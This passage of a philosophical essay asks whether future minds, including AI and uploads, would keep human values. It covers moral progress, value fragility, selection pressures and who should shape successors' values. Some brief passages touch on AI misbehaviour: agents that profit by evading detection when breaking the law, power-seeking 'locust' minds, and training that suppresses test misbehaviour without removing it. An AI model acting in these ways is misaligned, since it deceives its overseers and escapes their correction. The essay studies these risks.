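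*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) mainly challenges the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think that people often improve their moral beliefs by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. Their evidence includes an experiment on whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Participants who first considered pushing someone to his death then judged a less direct way of killing more harshly. But their judgments moved by only half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than coming to see slavery as an outrage. Many small shifts might add up, but only if people reason about morality often and the shifts last. The article reports finding no research that had followed people through everyday life to test this.

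Surveys that question the same people repeatedly show how often adults change their minds for good, whatever the cause. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied 183 questions that the American General Social Survey had asked the same people three times. Suppose a woman says in 2006 that abortion should be legal after rape, and in 2008 that it should not. If she has really changed her mind, her 2010 answer should match her 2008 answer. If her 2008 answer was a slip or a passing mood, her 2010 answer is as likely to match the one from 2006 as the one from 2008.

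Of the 2,259 people who answered this question all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference, about 18 people or less than 1 per cent of the total, is a sign of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions, and it affected no more than 5 per cent of people on any question. Gay rights was a partial exception, with some lasting change on all six questions about it.

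They conclude that public opinion changes mostly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) found even stronger support for this, using a new method and more than 500 questions. The original method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone's answers equally, and short surveys may also miss slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running surveys, points to evidence that people's values can change after major events in their lives.

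Generational change in moral views does not show that arguments had no effect. Max Planck thought that new scientific truths prevail because their opponents eventually die, yet physics has progressed rather than drifted. Young people may be persuaded by arguments before their opinions set, or they may just absorb their friends' opinions. Surveys usually cannot distinguish the two because they interview only adults.

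Generational change also leaves few people who could say whether the new values are better. If a grandmother dies opposed to gay marriage and her granddaughter always supports it, neither has changed her mind. Uploads who lived for a thousand years and kept their memories could provide much better evidence, as long as nobody had edited their values.

### Why Britain abolished slavery

People who believe in moral progress often cite the abolition of slavery, which historians have explained in very different ways. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the colonies. In 1944, the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain acted mainly out of economic interest, turning against slavery at about the time it stopped being economically useful. The sugar colonies had helped to finance British industry, but by the early nineteenth century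 they were in decline, and manufacturers who wanted free trade resented the protection that colonial sugar enjoyed.

Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave trade was still profitable in 1807 and that the colonies were not in decline, so Britain had acted against its own economic interests. Under the 1833 act, Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual budget, and paid the slaves nothing.

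If Drescher is right, something other than profit must explain why Parliament acted. About 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, many after reading accounts of the slave ships or seeing a diagram of how traders packed people into them. Kumar and Campbell think that people who learned such facts saw that they could not consistently condemn cruelty to some human beings and allow it to others. The philosopher Agnes Tam emphasises a different argument, that slavery was incompatible with British honour. Enslaved people also put pressure on Parliament by revolting. They defeated their masters in what became Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 made slavery look dangerous to keep.

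*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* explains why this kind of history cannot establish that reasoning caused the moral change. We know that information about slavery became easier to get and that opinion turned against it, but not whether the people who learned the facts were the ones who changed their minds. Some may have turned against slavery first and then looked for facts. Growing prosperity or social pressure could have caused both changes. And people who did respond to the facts may have felt pity or shame without reasoning about consistency.

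The last possibility is less damaging than it sounds, because a man who is horrified by the diagram of the ship has responded to a good reason for opposing the trade, even if he could not put it into an argument. The other gaps are harder to fill because nobody can interview the petitioners now.

The timing is also puzzling, because Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, had already argued that nobody could own a being made in the image of God. If the argument was good in 1792, it was good 1,400 years earlier, when it had little effect. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, Hanson argues more generally that the moral arguments each generation cites look much like ones people knew long before, whereas a new statistical test visibly changes how statisticians work. He suspects that people mostly use moral arguments to justify what they already wanted to do.

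Economic and political conditions probably determined when the argument could get a hearing, but this does not make abolition a case of drift. Suppose a judge stops taking bribes because his salary has gone up. The raise explains why he changed, but his verdicts now follow the evidence. Prosperity may similarly have allowed people who did not depend on slavery to consider it honestly. So when a posthuman's values differ from ours, it matters whether the change removed something that had distorted human judgment, such as fear or self-interest, or added a new distortion. We cannot tell which just from knowing that the cause was economic or technical.

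### Whether a shared trend is evidence of moral truth

Michael Huemer thinks the long trend in human values is evidence for moral realism. In Europe, the murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, and democracy has spread from no countries in 1800 to about half of them. Huemer also cites the decline of torture, conquest, racial segregation and laws that kept women from voting. He calls all these changes liberal, meaning they fit an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individuals and opposes needless violence.

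Huemer then argues by elimination. Genes cannot have changed quickly enough to explain the trend. Saying that our culture teaches us to oppose slavery does not explain why the culture changed, and random change would not have gone the same way on so many issues in so many countries. He concludes that liberal values are objectively correct and that people have gradually come to recognise this.

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that moral anti-realism explains the same history better, and that anti-realists have more possible explanations to draw on than Huemer allows. One of these is prosperity. Huemer dismisses the idea that people might have a built-in tendency to become more liberal when their society is rich, because he sees no reason for it to have evolved. Hanson replies in *Testing Moral Progress* that we rarely have a full explanation of how genes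 lead to values in different cultures. He thinks that as people get richer, they return to the values of foragers, which farming had suppressed.

The agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the countries did not reach their views independently. Britain used treaties and its navy to make other states give up the slave trade, and European empires imposed their laws on much of the world. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes this objection to the philosopher Michael Smith, who expects fully rational people to agree because moral debate has tended to produce agreement in the past. If people can also come to agree through causes other than reasoning, realists have to show that reasoning produced the agreement they cite.

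Moral progress does not require moral realism. *Moral Teleology* defends the idea that history has some moral direction, but it explains welcome moral changes by cultural evolution and rejects realist accounts of them.

If Huemer is right, posthumans able to recognise moral truths should also become more liberal as they learn more, even if they began with very different feelings, and should eventually acquire any liberal values they lacked at first. But Huemer claims only that some people have moral insight some of the time, and that it may take centuries to have an effect. A posthuman without whatever capacity gives humans this insight could remain mistaken for ever.

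### Judging change by the standards it produced

Huemer's list of improvements also relies on circular reasoning. We call the end of slavery progress by standards that became common because slavery ended. If the slaveholders had prevailed, their descendants might now count the rise of order and obedience as progress. The examples can also be chosen to fit the conclusion. Someone who chose factory farming, in which people now confine and kill tens of billions of animals a year, could argue that morality has declined.

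Some of the standards we use to judge moral change are older than the change itself, so the judgment is not completely circular. Enslaved people objected to their own enslavement long before anyone abolished slavery. They did not all object to slavery itself, since some freed slaves in ancient Rome bought slaves of their own. Many slave owners also professed a religion that told them to treat others as they would wish to be treated. And some defended slavery with factual claims, such as that slaves were content, which were false whatever one's moral standards.

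Posthumans who had abandoned friendship could likewise appeal to standards older than the change. They could show us that friendship rested on a factual mistake, or that it harmed people in ways we already consider serious. If they could appeal only to values they acquired after the change, we would have no more reason to believe them than to believe the slaveholders' descendants.

### Values shaped by evolution

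Sharon Street doubts that human values could have tracked an independent moral truth. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we value, since people who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants. Street asks moral realists how this influence relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have pushed us towards the truth. If they are related, realists have to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks that is poor science, because we don't need to suppose that people detected moral truths to explain why those who loved their children survived.

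A realist can answer that people correct their evolved attitudes by reflection, as when they overcome a dislike of strangers. Street replies that this reflection relies on other values, which evolution has also influenced. Huemer could also argue that evolution would not lead us to expect liberal values, and that this makes them more trustworthy. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, therefore advises critics of realism to look beyond evolution. To challenge Huemer, they need to show that the best historical explanation of changes like abolition does not rely on moral truths.

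Street thinks that what is valuable for someone depends on that person's own values and what follows from them, so people can have good reasons to change and not all moral change is drift. A woman who cares about fairness has a reason to stop underpaying her cleaner, whether or not fairness has value independent of what anyone cares about. But a posthuman whose basic concerns came from engineers might have no such reason, and it need not be making a mistake. On Street's view, we could not expect it to adopt our values by thinking harder. The case is no easier for realists, who would have to explain why engineers, or evolution, would produce a mind that tracks moral truth.

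Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer another evolutionary explanation, but theirs leaves more room for reasons. Strangers could bring our ancestors disease, take their food or attack them, but they could also be useful partners. People who were hostile when they saw signs of danger and friendlier otherwise would have done better than people who always behaved the same way. Buchanan and Powell argue that we have inherited this flexible response. Members of a safe, healthy and prosperous society can extend moral concern to outsiders and think critically about their own rules. This is the evolutionary explanation that Huemer could not find.

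Buchanan and Powell's account also implies that inclusive morality can lapse. An epidemic or a war can set off the old response, and so can a politician who describes immigrants as vermin, even when there is no danger. Support for immigrants' rights fell as migration grew, which fits this account well. Canada and Hong Kong show that prosperity alone is not enough, but Buchanan and Powell can accept that, because they think good conditions only make inclusive morality possible.

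Posthumans might not share the human tendency to be hostile to outsiders when threatened and kinder when safe. Uploaded minds cannot catch influenza, so they might lose one reason to fear strangers, or they might come to fear visiting minds that carry malicious code. Engineers could remove the hostility and make concern for outsiders permanent, or they could make the hostility permanent, so that no amount of safety would reduce it. If posthumans did keep the human response, a generous society of them might become cruel in its first serious crisis.

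### Evidence that would help to decide

Some findings would clearly favour reasons over drift as an explanation of moral change. Researchers could give people in many countries the best arguments on both sides of an issue and question them again ten years later. If people with very different upbringings moved the same way and stayed there, it would be hard to attribute the change to fashion. The survival of inclusive values through a long depression or epidemic would also be evidence for reasons, because values that depended only on comfort should fade with it. But if careful exposure to argument made no lasting difference, and acceptance of immigrants or gay people rose and fell with incomes, drift would be the better explanation.

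Even excellent evidence of this kind would reveal little about posthumans, because all of it comes from one species. People in Greece and the United States have different histories but the same kind of brain, and almost everyone in both countries objects to being hurt or cheated. The surveys also cover only about forty years, during which nobody could redesign their own motives.

According to moral argument theory, opinion on gay marriage shifted because everyone responded to arguments about harm and fairness, while only some people responded to arguments about authority and purity. By the same mechanism, in a posthuman population where everyone responded to appeals to authority and only some cared about harm, open discussion would gradually lead people to favour whatever the authorities approved of.

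## Whether values survive small errors, copying and competition

Posthumans could lose human values even if they sincerely wanted to keep them and nobody argued against them. The makers of a successor might get its values slightly wrong. Lineages that gave up a value that took resources to uphold might outgrow those that kept it. Parents might also pass a value on imperfectly, so that a little of it disappeared in every generation.

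### A future with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it have inherited human values reliably and in detail. He would welcome successors unlike us, a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and he expects something like that if things go well. But he thinks such a future will come about only if somebody wants it, and that a mind with nearly all our values might want something else entirely.

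Yudkowsky argues that there is more than one human value whose loss would by itself ruin the future, but he does not claim this of every value. He gives three examples. A mind that had every human value except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value all the feelings that humans enjoy but not care whether they were about anything real. It would feel that it had found the perfect lover, helped a friend and made an important discovery, without having done any of these things. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible.

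An intelligent mind has a reason to try new things, since that is how it finds better ones, but Yudkowsky argues that this reason lasts only until it finds something good enough to stick with. A diner who cared only about the quality of each meal would try the restaurants in a new town and then eat at the best one every night. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of how we evolved. He thinks a mind without this value would never restore it, since none of its other values would give it a reason to. A lineage that kept 95 per cent of its commitments at each step could therefore do irreparable damage at the first step, if the 5 per cent it lost included a value like this one.

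Some people think these futures would have value. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions friends who endorse endlessly repeated bliss or life inside an experience machine. He dislikes experience machines himself, but he would still strongly prefer a universe full of bliss to one full of paperclips.

### What extreme optimisation does to a near miss

Yudkowsky's examples all leave out a value entirely. People who argue that smaller errors are dangerous too usually appeal to extreme optimisation, which means searching a vast range of possible futures for the one that scores highest on some measure. Suppose successors use a measure of value slightly different from ours. The two measures might give the same scores to every future anyone has considered so far. But powerful successors would consider many more, and the two measures might give completely different scores to the future they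 rank highest. Carlsmith discusses this under the name "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it.

A small error and a wide search are not enough to produce this result. Suppose that both measures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and correlate at 0.9 throughout. If we score futures in standard deviations above the average, the expected score on one measure is 0.9 times the score on the other. Successors who chose a future that scored 6 on their measure, about the best in a billion, would on average get one that scored 5.4 on ours, about the best in 30 million. If they searched harder and found a future that scored 8 on their measure, the average score on ours would rise to 7.2. We would expect to score a tenth lower than if they had searched using our measure, but more optimisation would still leave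 us better off.

The outcome is bad only if the correlation fails at the extremes. Suppose that one future in a million contains a loophole that adds up to a million points to the successors' score and nothing to ours. Among a billion futures there would be about a thousand loopholes, and the successors would almost certainly pick the future with the biggest. That future would score about zero on our measure, on average, because the size of a loophole is unrelated to real value. Testing might not reveal the problem in advance. Someone who checked ten thousand futures would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no loophole, in which case they would still measure a correlation of 0.9.

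Even then, zero only means average, so the argument also depends on an average future being nearly worthless. This is plausible if we average over every possible arrangement of matter, since most of them contain nothing of interest. It is much less plausible for successors who only choose between ways of running a city, because an average choice would give them an ordinary city.

The kind of error the makers commit also matters. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes usually have small effects, but that putting a minus sign in front of a description of our values would produce the worst outcome possible. If people want a room at 20 degrees, hardly anyone will notice if a machine aims for 20.5, but they will freeze or burn if it tries to get as far from 20 as it can.

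In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky's examples. She compares his omissions, such as consciousness, to forgetting nostrils when describing a face. Someone writing a description by hand might forget them, but a program that learns from many pictures of faces does not, and its mistakes are usually small enough that the result still looks like a face. Grace expects that successors who learned human values from examples would also get them somewhat wrong, but would not leave out consciousness.

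A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a good life needs both friendship and novelty, and its worth is the square root of their product. With 100 units of effort, the best plan is to spend 50 on each, which gives a life worth 50. Successors who cared a bit too much about friendship might spend 60 on it and 40 on novelty, and their lives would be worth about 49. If they cared nothing for novelty, they would spend all 100 on friendship and their lives would be worth nothing. So even if Yudkowsky is right that some values are indispensable, getting their relative importance slightly wrong may do little harm.

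One of Grace's readers replied that anything trying to maximise a learned model of morality would find "bugs" in it to exploit. This is a problem for her analogy. A program that has learned about faces can produce a convincing typical face, but the image it rates as most face-like may be a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face. Grace's comparison therefore suits successors who live by their values roughly as people do, making friends and being reasonably content with them, better than successors who search for the most friendship-like way to arrange the galaxy's matter.

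Grace also doubts that an error would be permanent. Companies, political movements and many individuals already have aims that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. If flawed successors gained influence slowly, we might correct them faster than their flaws could do damage, and Grace thinks whether we could is an empirical question. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that a target can be narrow and still be easy to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. Engineers still wanted aircraft to fly after a crash, though, whereas a population that had lost its dislike of repetition would see nothing to fix.

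### Whether we could trust each other

Carlsmith points out that if slight differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, those between humans should be too. In ordinary life, classical utilitarians agree about nearly everything with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure might each find the other's perfect universe worthless. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city but end up on opposite sides of the map.

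The argument also implies that you could not trust your own later self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change your values slightly for no good reason. Anyone who fully accepted the argument would conclude that the future is safe only if they become its dictator immediately, before they have time to change. Carlsmith calls this outlook, which neither he nor Yudkowsky holds, a deeper atheism because it puts no faith in anything beyond the present self.

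People usually avoid this conclusion by supposing that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but calls it a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Small differences in values may also do less harm than the argument assumes. Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given control of the future, would create one far better by his standards than a future full of paperclips. That seems right, and if so, posthumans could hold a fair range of values around our own without ruining everything. But the evidence is limited, since nobody has ever had that much power.

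Much of the apparent danger comes from assuming that a single mind has that power. Human societies rely partly on laws, rival institutions and other limits on what any one person can do, and have never relied on everyone having the same values. Carlsmith later argued, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, that alien motives are much less worrying in minds that aren't built to pursue long-term goals as hard as they can. A reader of his earlier essay also pointed out that ordinary population growth fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and that few of us think we would be better off with a tenth as many neighbours.

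Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from the absence of a dictator. If a hundred minds shared the galaxy and each wanted a different kind of office supply, the result would still be dismal, even though none of them would be a dictator. Some of those with power have to care about good things and keep enough power to protect those things.

### Prosperity with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom worried that people with good values might lose power even if they made no mistakes. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described two ways free choices and natural selection could produce a thriving civilisation that contained nothing we care about.

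In the first scenario, uploads can hire specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. One might first hire a program to do her accounts, because it is quicker and more accurate. Later she hires others to write her letters, manage her investments and eventually make her decisions. Each step is sensible, and uploads who take it earn more, so they can afford to run more copies of themselves. In the end, the whole economy might consist of programs that trade with each other but are not conscious. Bostrom imagines a society that contains structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but nobody whose welfare matters.

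In the second scenario, posthumans do nothing but work. Music, jokes and dancing may have flourished among humans partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of health and intelligence. Posthumans might be able to check each other's abilities directly, and those who still gave parties would then fall behind those who didn't. The party-givers might become rarer with each generation even if they remained as fond of parties as ever.

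### Selection and imperfect copying

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates two ways in which the average of any trait can change from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* measures the trait in each parent, *w* is the number of successors that parent has, and *w̄* is the average number. The first term measures selection, and is negative if parents with more of the trait tend to have fewer successors. The second term measures imperfect copying. In it, Δ*z* is the average difference between a parent and its own successors, and parents with more successors count for more. The equation is true by definition for any population with parents and successors, so it applies to uploads and machines as well as to animals. But it describes only one step, and we need further assumptions to predict what happens over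 many steps.

Suppose that 90 per cent of lineages hold some value, such as caring for the old, and that it makes them grow 1 per cent more slowly per generation than the rest. Count each lineage as 1 if it holds the value and 0 if it doesn't, and assume for now that successors copy their parents perfectly. The second term is then zero, and selection lowers the share of holders from 90 per cent to 89.91 per cent in the first generation. Nobody would notice. But the ratio of holders to others goes on shrinking by 1 per cent each time, with these results:

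| Cost of the value per generation | Generations until half hold it | Generations until 1 per cent hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 219 | 676 |
| 10% | 21 | 65 |

Caring for the old would go from nearly universal to a minority concern in 219 generations, which is nearly 5,500 years for people who have children at 25. Uploads who copied themselves every month would go through that many generations in 18 years. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) suggests that artificial minds might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a hundred generations an hour, the same change would take a little over two hours.

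Copying errors can matter more than selection. Suppose that one in a hundred successors of parents who hold the value fails to acquire it. In the first generation, this lowers the share of holders by about 0.9 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as selection does. Selection is weak at that stage because only a tenth of the population lacks the value and can outgrow the rest. A society worried about losing a value might therefore do better to improve how it brings up its young than to reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding it.

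Imperfect copying can also work in the value's favour. If nine in every thousand successors of parents without the value took it up, and holders passed it on perfectly, the share holding it would stay at 90 per cent even if holders had 1 per cent fewer successors. If they had 10 per cent fewer, it would take 90 in every thousand. Benedictine monks have no children, but their order has lasted some 1,500 years by recruiting outsiders. So a value can survive even if its holders have fewer successors, provided they can keep persuading others to adopt it. The successors of uploads who copied themselves exactly would be harder to recruit, since they would start out as adults with settled opinions.

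The calculation also assumes that the competitive disadvantage of holding a value is fixed, which may be wrong for some of the values people care about most. Hendrycks expects an artificial agent that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law to outperform one that never breaks it, because it has more options. That holds if the police are easy to fool and others are willing to deal with cheats. But an agent with a reputation for honesty may get contracts that others cannot, and honesty could then spread by the same process that Hendrycks fears. Concern for beings who have nothing to trade is more at risk, because nobody rewards agents for having it.

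### Whether good values can keep up

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes who does the work from whose values direct it. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children do not need to be good at fighting themselves. Carlsmith thinks unaltered humans will eventually be unable to compete at almost any kind of work. Their values might still do well if more capable minds worked for them.

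Carlsmith also presents an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that good values need not be a handicap. Someone who wants a happy universe and someone who wants paperclips both need resources first. The person with good values can copy whatever the rival does to get resources, and act differently only when using them. Lineages that cared for the old could postpone that care while the competition lasted, and so avoid the 1 per cent disadvantage.

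Postponing values until competition ends works badly for values that people have to practise. The old people who need care this year will be dead by the time the competition ends, if it ever does. After 200 generations of postponement, the young would not know what their ancestors had been waiting to do. Carlsmith sees a more general danger, that selection would favour beings who came to want power for its own sake rather than as a means.

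He lists several other ways good values could be a disadvantage. Those who hold them may refuse to lie or steal, or may have frail humans to protect. They will be reluctant to use the most effective strategy if it involves suffering, while a rival may use it without hesitating. They may also use resources to ensure that their successors share their values, which less scrupulous competitors need not do.

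His starkest example is a being he calls a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A being that wanted galaxies for any other purpose, even making paperclips, would consider this a waste. Two beings with such purposes, caught in a wasteful race, would both gain from agreeing to slow down, but locusts would have no reason to agree because they want the race itself.

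Carlsmith is not sure that a universe of locusts would be as empty as it sounds. They would need to be very intelligent, with spaceships and good science, and they would be conscious if any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, although he doubts that kindness to the weak would. He compares the result to wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. On this view, competition might preserve some of what we value by accident. That is a poor substitute for beings who care about it, and Carlsmith thinks a really terrible outcome is likely enough that we should not simply let competition run.

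### The price of coordination

If the beings we care about cannot win an unrestricted competition, Bostrom's remedy is for a body with authority over everyone to change the rules so that they can. He calls a world order with a single decision-maker at the top a "singleton", and says it could take many forms, including a democracy.

In the example above, the intervention could be very mild and seems worthwhile. An authority could take 0.9 percentage points of growth from lineages that did not care for the old and use it to give the other lineages an extra 0.1 points. Everyone would then grow at the same rate, and the share of holders would stay at 90 per cent.

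A tax on lineages that drop a value would be harder to enforce than to set. The authority would have to know which lineages really held the value, and the others would have a motive to pretend they did. It would also have to reach every lineage, because a colony that escaped and grew 1 per cent faster than the rest in each generation would eventually outnumber them. The authority would therefore have to inspect minds and control who left for as long as dropping the value remained an advantage.

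Carlsmith thinks preventive measures against locusts would have to go further, perhaps including bans on creating certain minds and limits on reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one of them would overthrow him. The controls might be run incompetently or tyrannically, or might end all growth and discovery, and an authority with such powers could use them to make its own values permanent. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from beings like locusts.

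How much restraint is needed depends partly on facts about physics and warfare that nobody knows yet. One of Carlsmith's readers thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reached a region of space first could defend it with few resources. If so, lineages whose values slowed their growth could keep what they had even while others outgrew them, and their falling share of total resources would matter much less. Someone in his audience worried that a civilisation that had learned to restrain itself might meet aliens that had not, and lose to them. Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are near enough to matter.

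For someone like Hanson, who accepts in *Earth a status report* that evolution will go on changing his descendants' values, Bostrom's remedy isn't worth even a small sacrifice. But people who would be sorry to see care for the old disappear have a reason to give up something to keep it. The small tax shows that they could keep it by giving up little if they acted while most lineages still held the value and would consent to the rules. They would have to give up much more once they were a minority who had to impose the rules on everyone else.

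### Teaching values to an artificial mind

Recent AI research gives some direct evidence about how well people can pass values on to minds they make. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained some of Anthropic's older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and this cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, training on cases like those in the test suppressed the bad behaviour it measured but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could adopt different values after identical later training if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. When Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added stories and articles about well-behaved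 AI to a small model's training data, it chose the worse of two actions in 9 per cent of written scenarios instead of 45 per cent, and much of the benefit survived later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents from the same collection depicting good and bad AI behaviour made little difference to another model in more realistic tests.

This evidence is weak as a guide to long lineages, because it covers a single step from human makers to a machine. The makers could compare the result with their own values and try again, whereas later generations might have only altered values to compare it with. The experiments also measured what models did in tests over a short period, with no rival lineages to compete against. Small differences in copying would matter over many steps. If 0.1 per cent of holders lost a value at each step, 95 per cent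 would still have it after fifty steps, but if 1 per cent lost it, only about 60 per cent would. Researchers who still get conflicting results about whether a method works cannot measure differences that fine. The evidence is also weak grounds for pessimism, because a finished model, unlike a person, can be copied exactly.

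## Whose values a successor should inherit

If people learn to pass on values accurately, they will have to decide which values to pass on. They might copy their own, or work out what humanity would want after long reflection, or leave most of the decision to the successors. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary critic, thought that nobody could use this power well without accepting a morality that they had not designed. (David Lewis, whose theory of value Bostrom relied on, is a different person.)

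### The power of one generation over the rest

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis argues that humanity's power over nature always turns out to be some people's power over other people. Those who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry you, and those who own radio stations can fill your house with propaganda. With contraception, the living decide who will live later. Lewis then imagines people gaining complete control over human character through breeding, education and applied psychology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

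1. A generation that could give its descendants any character it chose would have power over everyone who came after it.
2. Within that generation, only a few people would make the choice.
3. Those people would regard moral beliefs as things they could manufacture, so they could not use any moral belief to decide what to manufacture.
4. Without moral beliefs to guide them, they would have only their impulses.
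5. Therefore the impulses of a few people would govern the rest of humanity for ever.

Lewis calls these people the Conditioners. Step 1 implies that each generation born after them has less power than the one before, though people often imagine the reverse. The last humans might have better machines than anyone in history, but the Conditioners would have decided long before what the machines were for.

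Adults have always tried to shape the young, and Lewis is glad that they have mostly failed. John Locke, he notes, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no aptitude for poetry. The Conditioners would have far more power than earlier teachers, and they would not consider themselves bound by the morality they taught, as traditional teachers did. Lewis compares traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

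Lewis calls traditional morality the Tao and thinks that Confucius, the Stoics and Jesus all taught versions of it. He allows it to change, but thinks only people who already accept it can change it. Someone who already believed they shouldn't do to others what they would hate to have done to them could see why "do as you would be done by" was an improvement. Lewis compares such a reformer to a great poet, who changes a language out of love for it, and contrasts the poet with a theorist who wants to simplify its spelling for commercial convenience.

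The argument depends mostly on step 3. The Conditioners might like to preserve a sense of duty, but they could not claim a duty to do so, because they would be deciding whether duty should survive. Lewis writes, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He expects them to act on whatever they happen to feel, which will depend on heredity, digestion and the weather.

### Whether shaping a successor is tyranny

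Carlsmith thinks that some people alive today could end up in much the same position as the Conditioners, because advanced AI may let them fix the values that guide the future. He also agrees that if there is a moral truth, losing sight of it would be a disaster. But he rejects the claim that without such a truth, anyone who shapes later values must be a tyrant.

That claim would also condemn ordinary parents. If there is no moral truth, a mother who teaches her toddler to share is also imposing her own will. She cannot avoid this by consulting the child's real values, because a toddler hardly has any yet. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Whatever the mother does, including nothing, will help form the child.

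Carlsmith also rejects the idea that the more freedom one generation uses, the less remains for the next. Suppose you can create one of two people, and whoever you create will receive a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips. You create Bob because you know he will choose joy. You have settled in advance how he will use the machine, but he can still think about it for as long as he likes. Nobody threatens him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. Similarly, if you learned that some powerful being had created you to pursue your present career, you would still be as free to resign as you were before.

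This shows that a designed successor can be free, but not that its designer did nothing wrong. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who populates the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy is as free as Bob, but the dictator has still wronged the people he shut out and ensured that nobody will ever notice the regime's faults.

Carlsmith replies to the argument about duty by saying that people must sometimes use their values to judge those same values. If we could make ourselves love cruelty, we could refuse because it would fill the world with suffering. We would be relying on our present dislike of suffering, but Lewis's reformers also rely on one part of their morality to correct another. Lewis could answer that the Conditioners know how to manufacture a dislike of suffering and so can no longer take it seriously. But a father who learns which hormones help him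 love his baby usually still thinks he has reason to feed her.

Carlsmith thinks the way we influence someone's values matters whether or not there is a moral truth. He is happy for people to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Developers train AI systems by a method closer to adjusting neurons, and a system might acquire concerns of its own before they have finished. If a Nazi were about to kill five children and there were no other way to stop him, Carlsmith would allow someone to shoot him with a dart that made him kind. He would be far more reluctant to use the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who spent her days stacking boxes of paperclips in her yard.

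Leaving successors' values to nature does not avoid the problem. Carlsmith points out that nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and that it has no special authority over what anyone should care about.

### Being someone else's project

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises a related objection to genetic design in *The Future of Human Nature*. He thinks people can regard each other as equals partly because nobody designed anybody else. A daughter can argue with her parents about how they brought her up, and later reject much of it. If they selected her genes to make her musical, she cannot reject that choice in the same way. She may come to feel that she shares the authorship of her life with them.

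Metapsychology's review, *The Future of Human Nature*, replies that a genome is not a program, because genes shape a person only together with many other influences. The parents may still get a daughter who prefers football. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, Habermas concedes that he has no unanswerable argument and that his objection would fail if an alteration gave the new person more choices. Preventing a severe childhood illness would presumably do that.

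The reply about genes is less reassuring for artificial minds, because engineers may be able to set a machine's first values much more directly than parents can choose a child's tastes. But an artificial mind could not exist without a design, and its makers could let it inspect and revise that design, which no child can yet do with her genes. Habermas's objection is therefore stronger against making a successor's first values impossible to revise than against giving it those values.

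Writers have suggested at least four things that people could pass on:

| What to pass on | Best argument for it | Main weakness | What happens to moral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values people hold now | It protects what we care about from drift and competition | It protects our mistakes too | It stops |
| What humanity would want on reflection | It could correct mistakes that we cannot yet see | People might still disagree | Someone predicts the result in advance |
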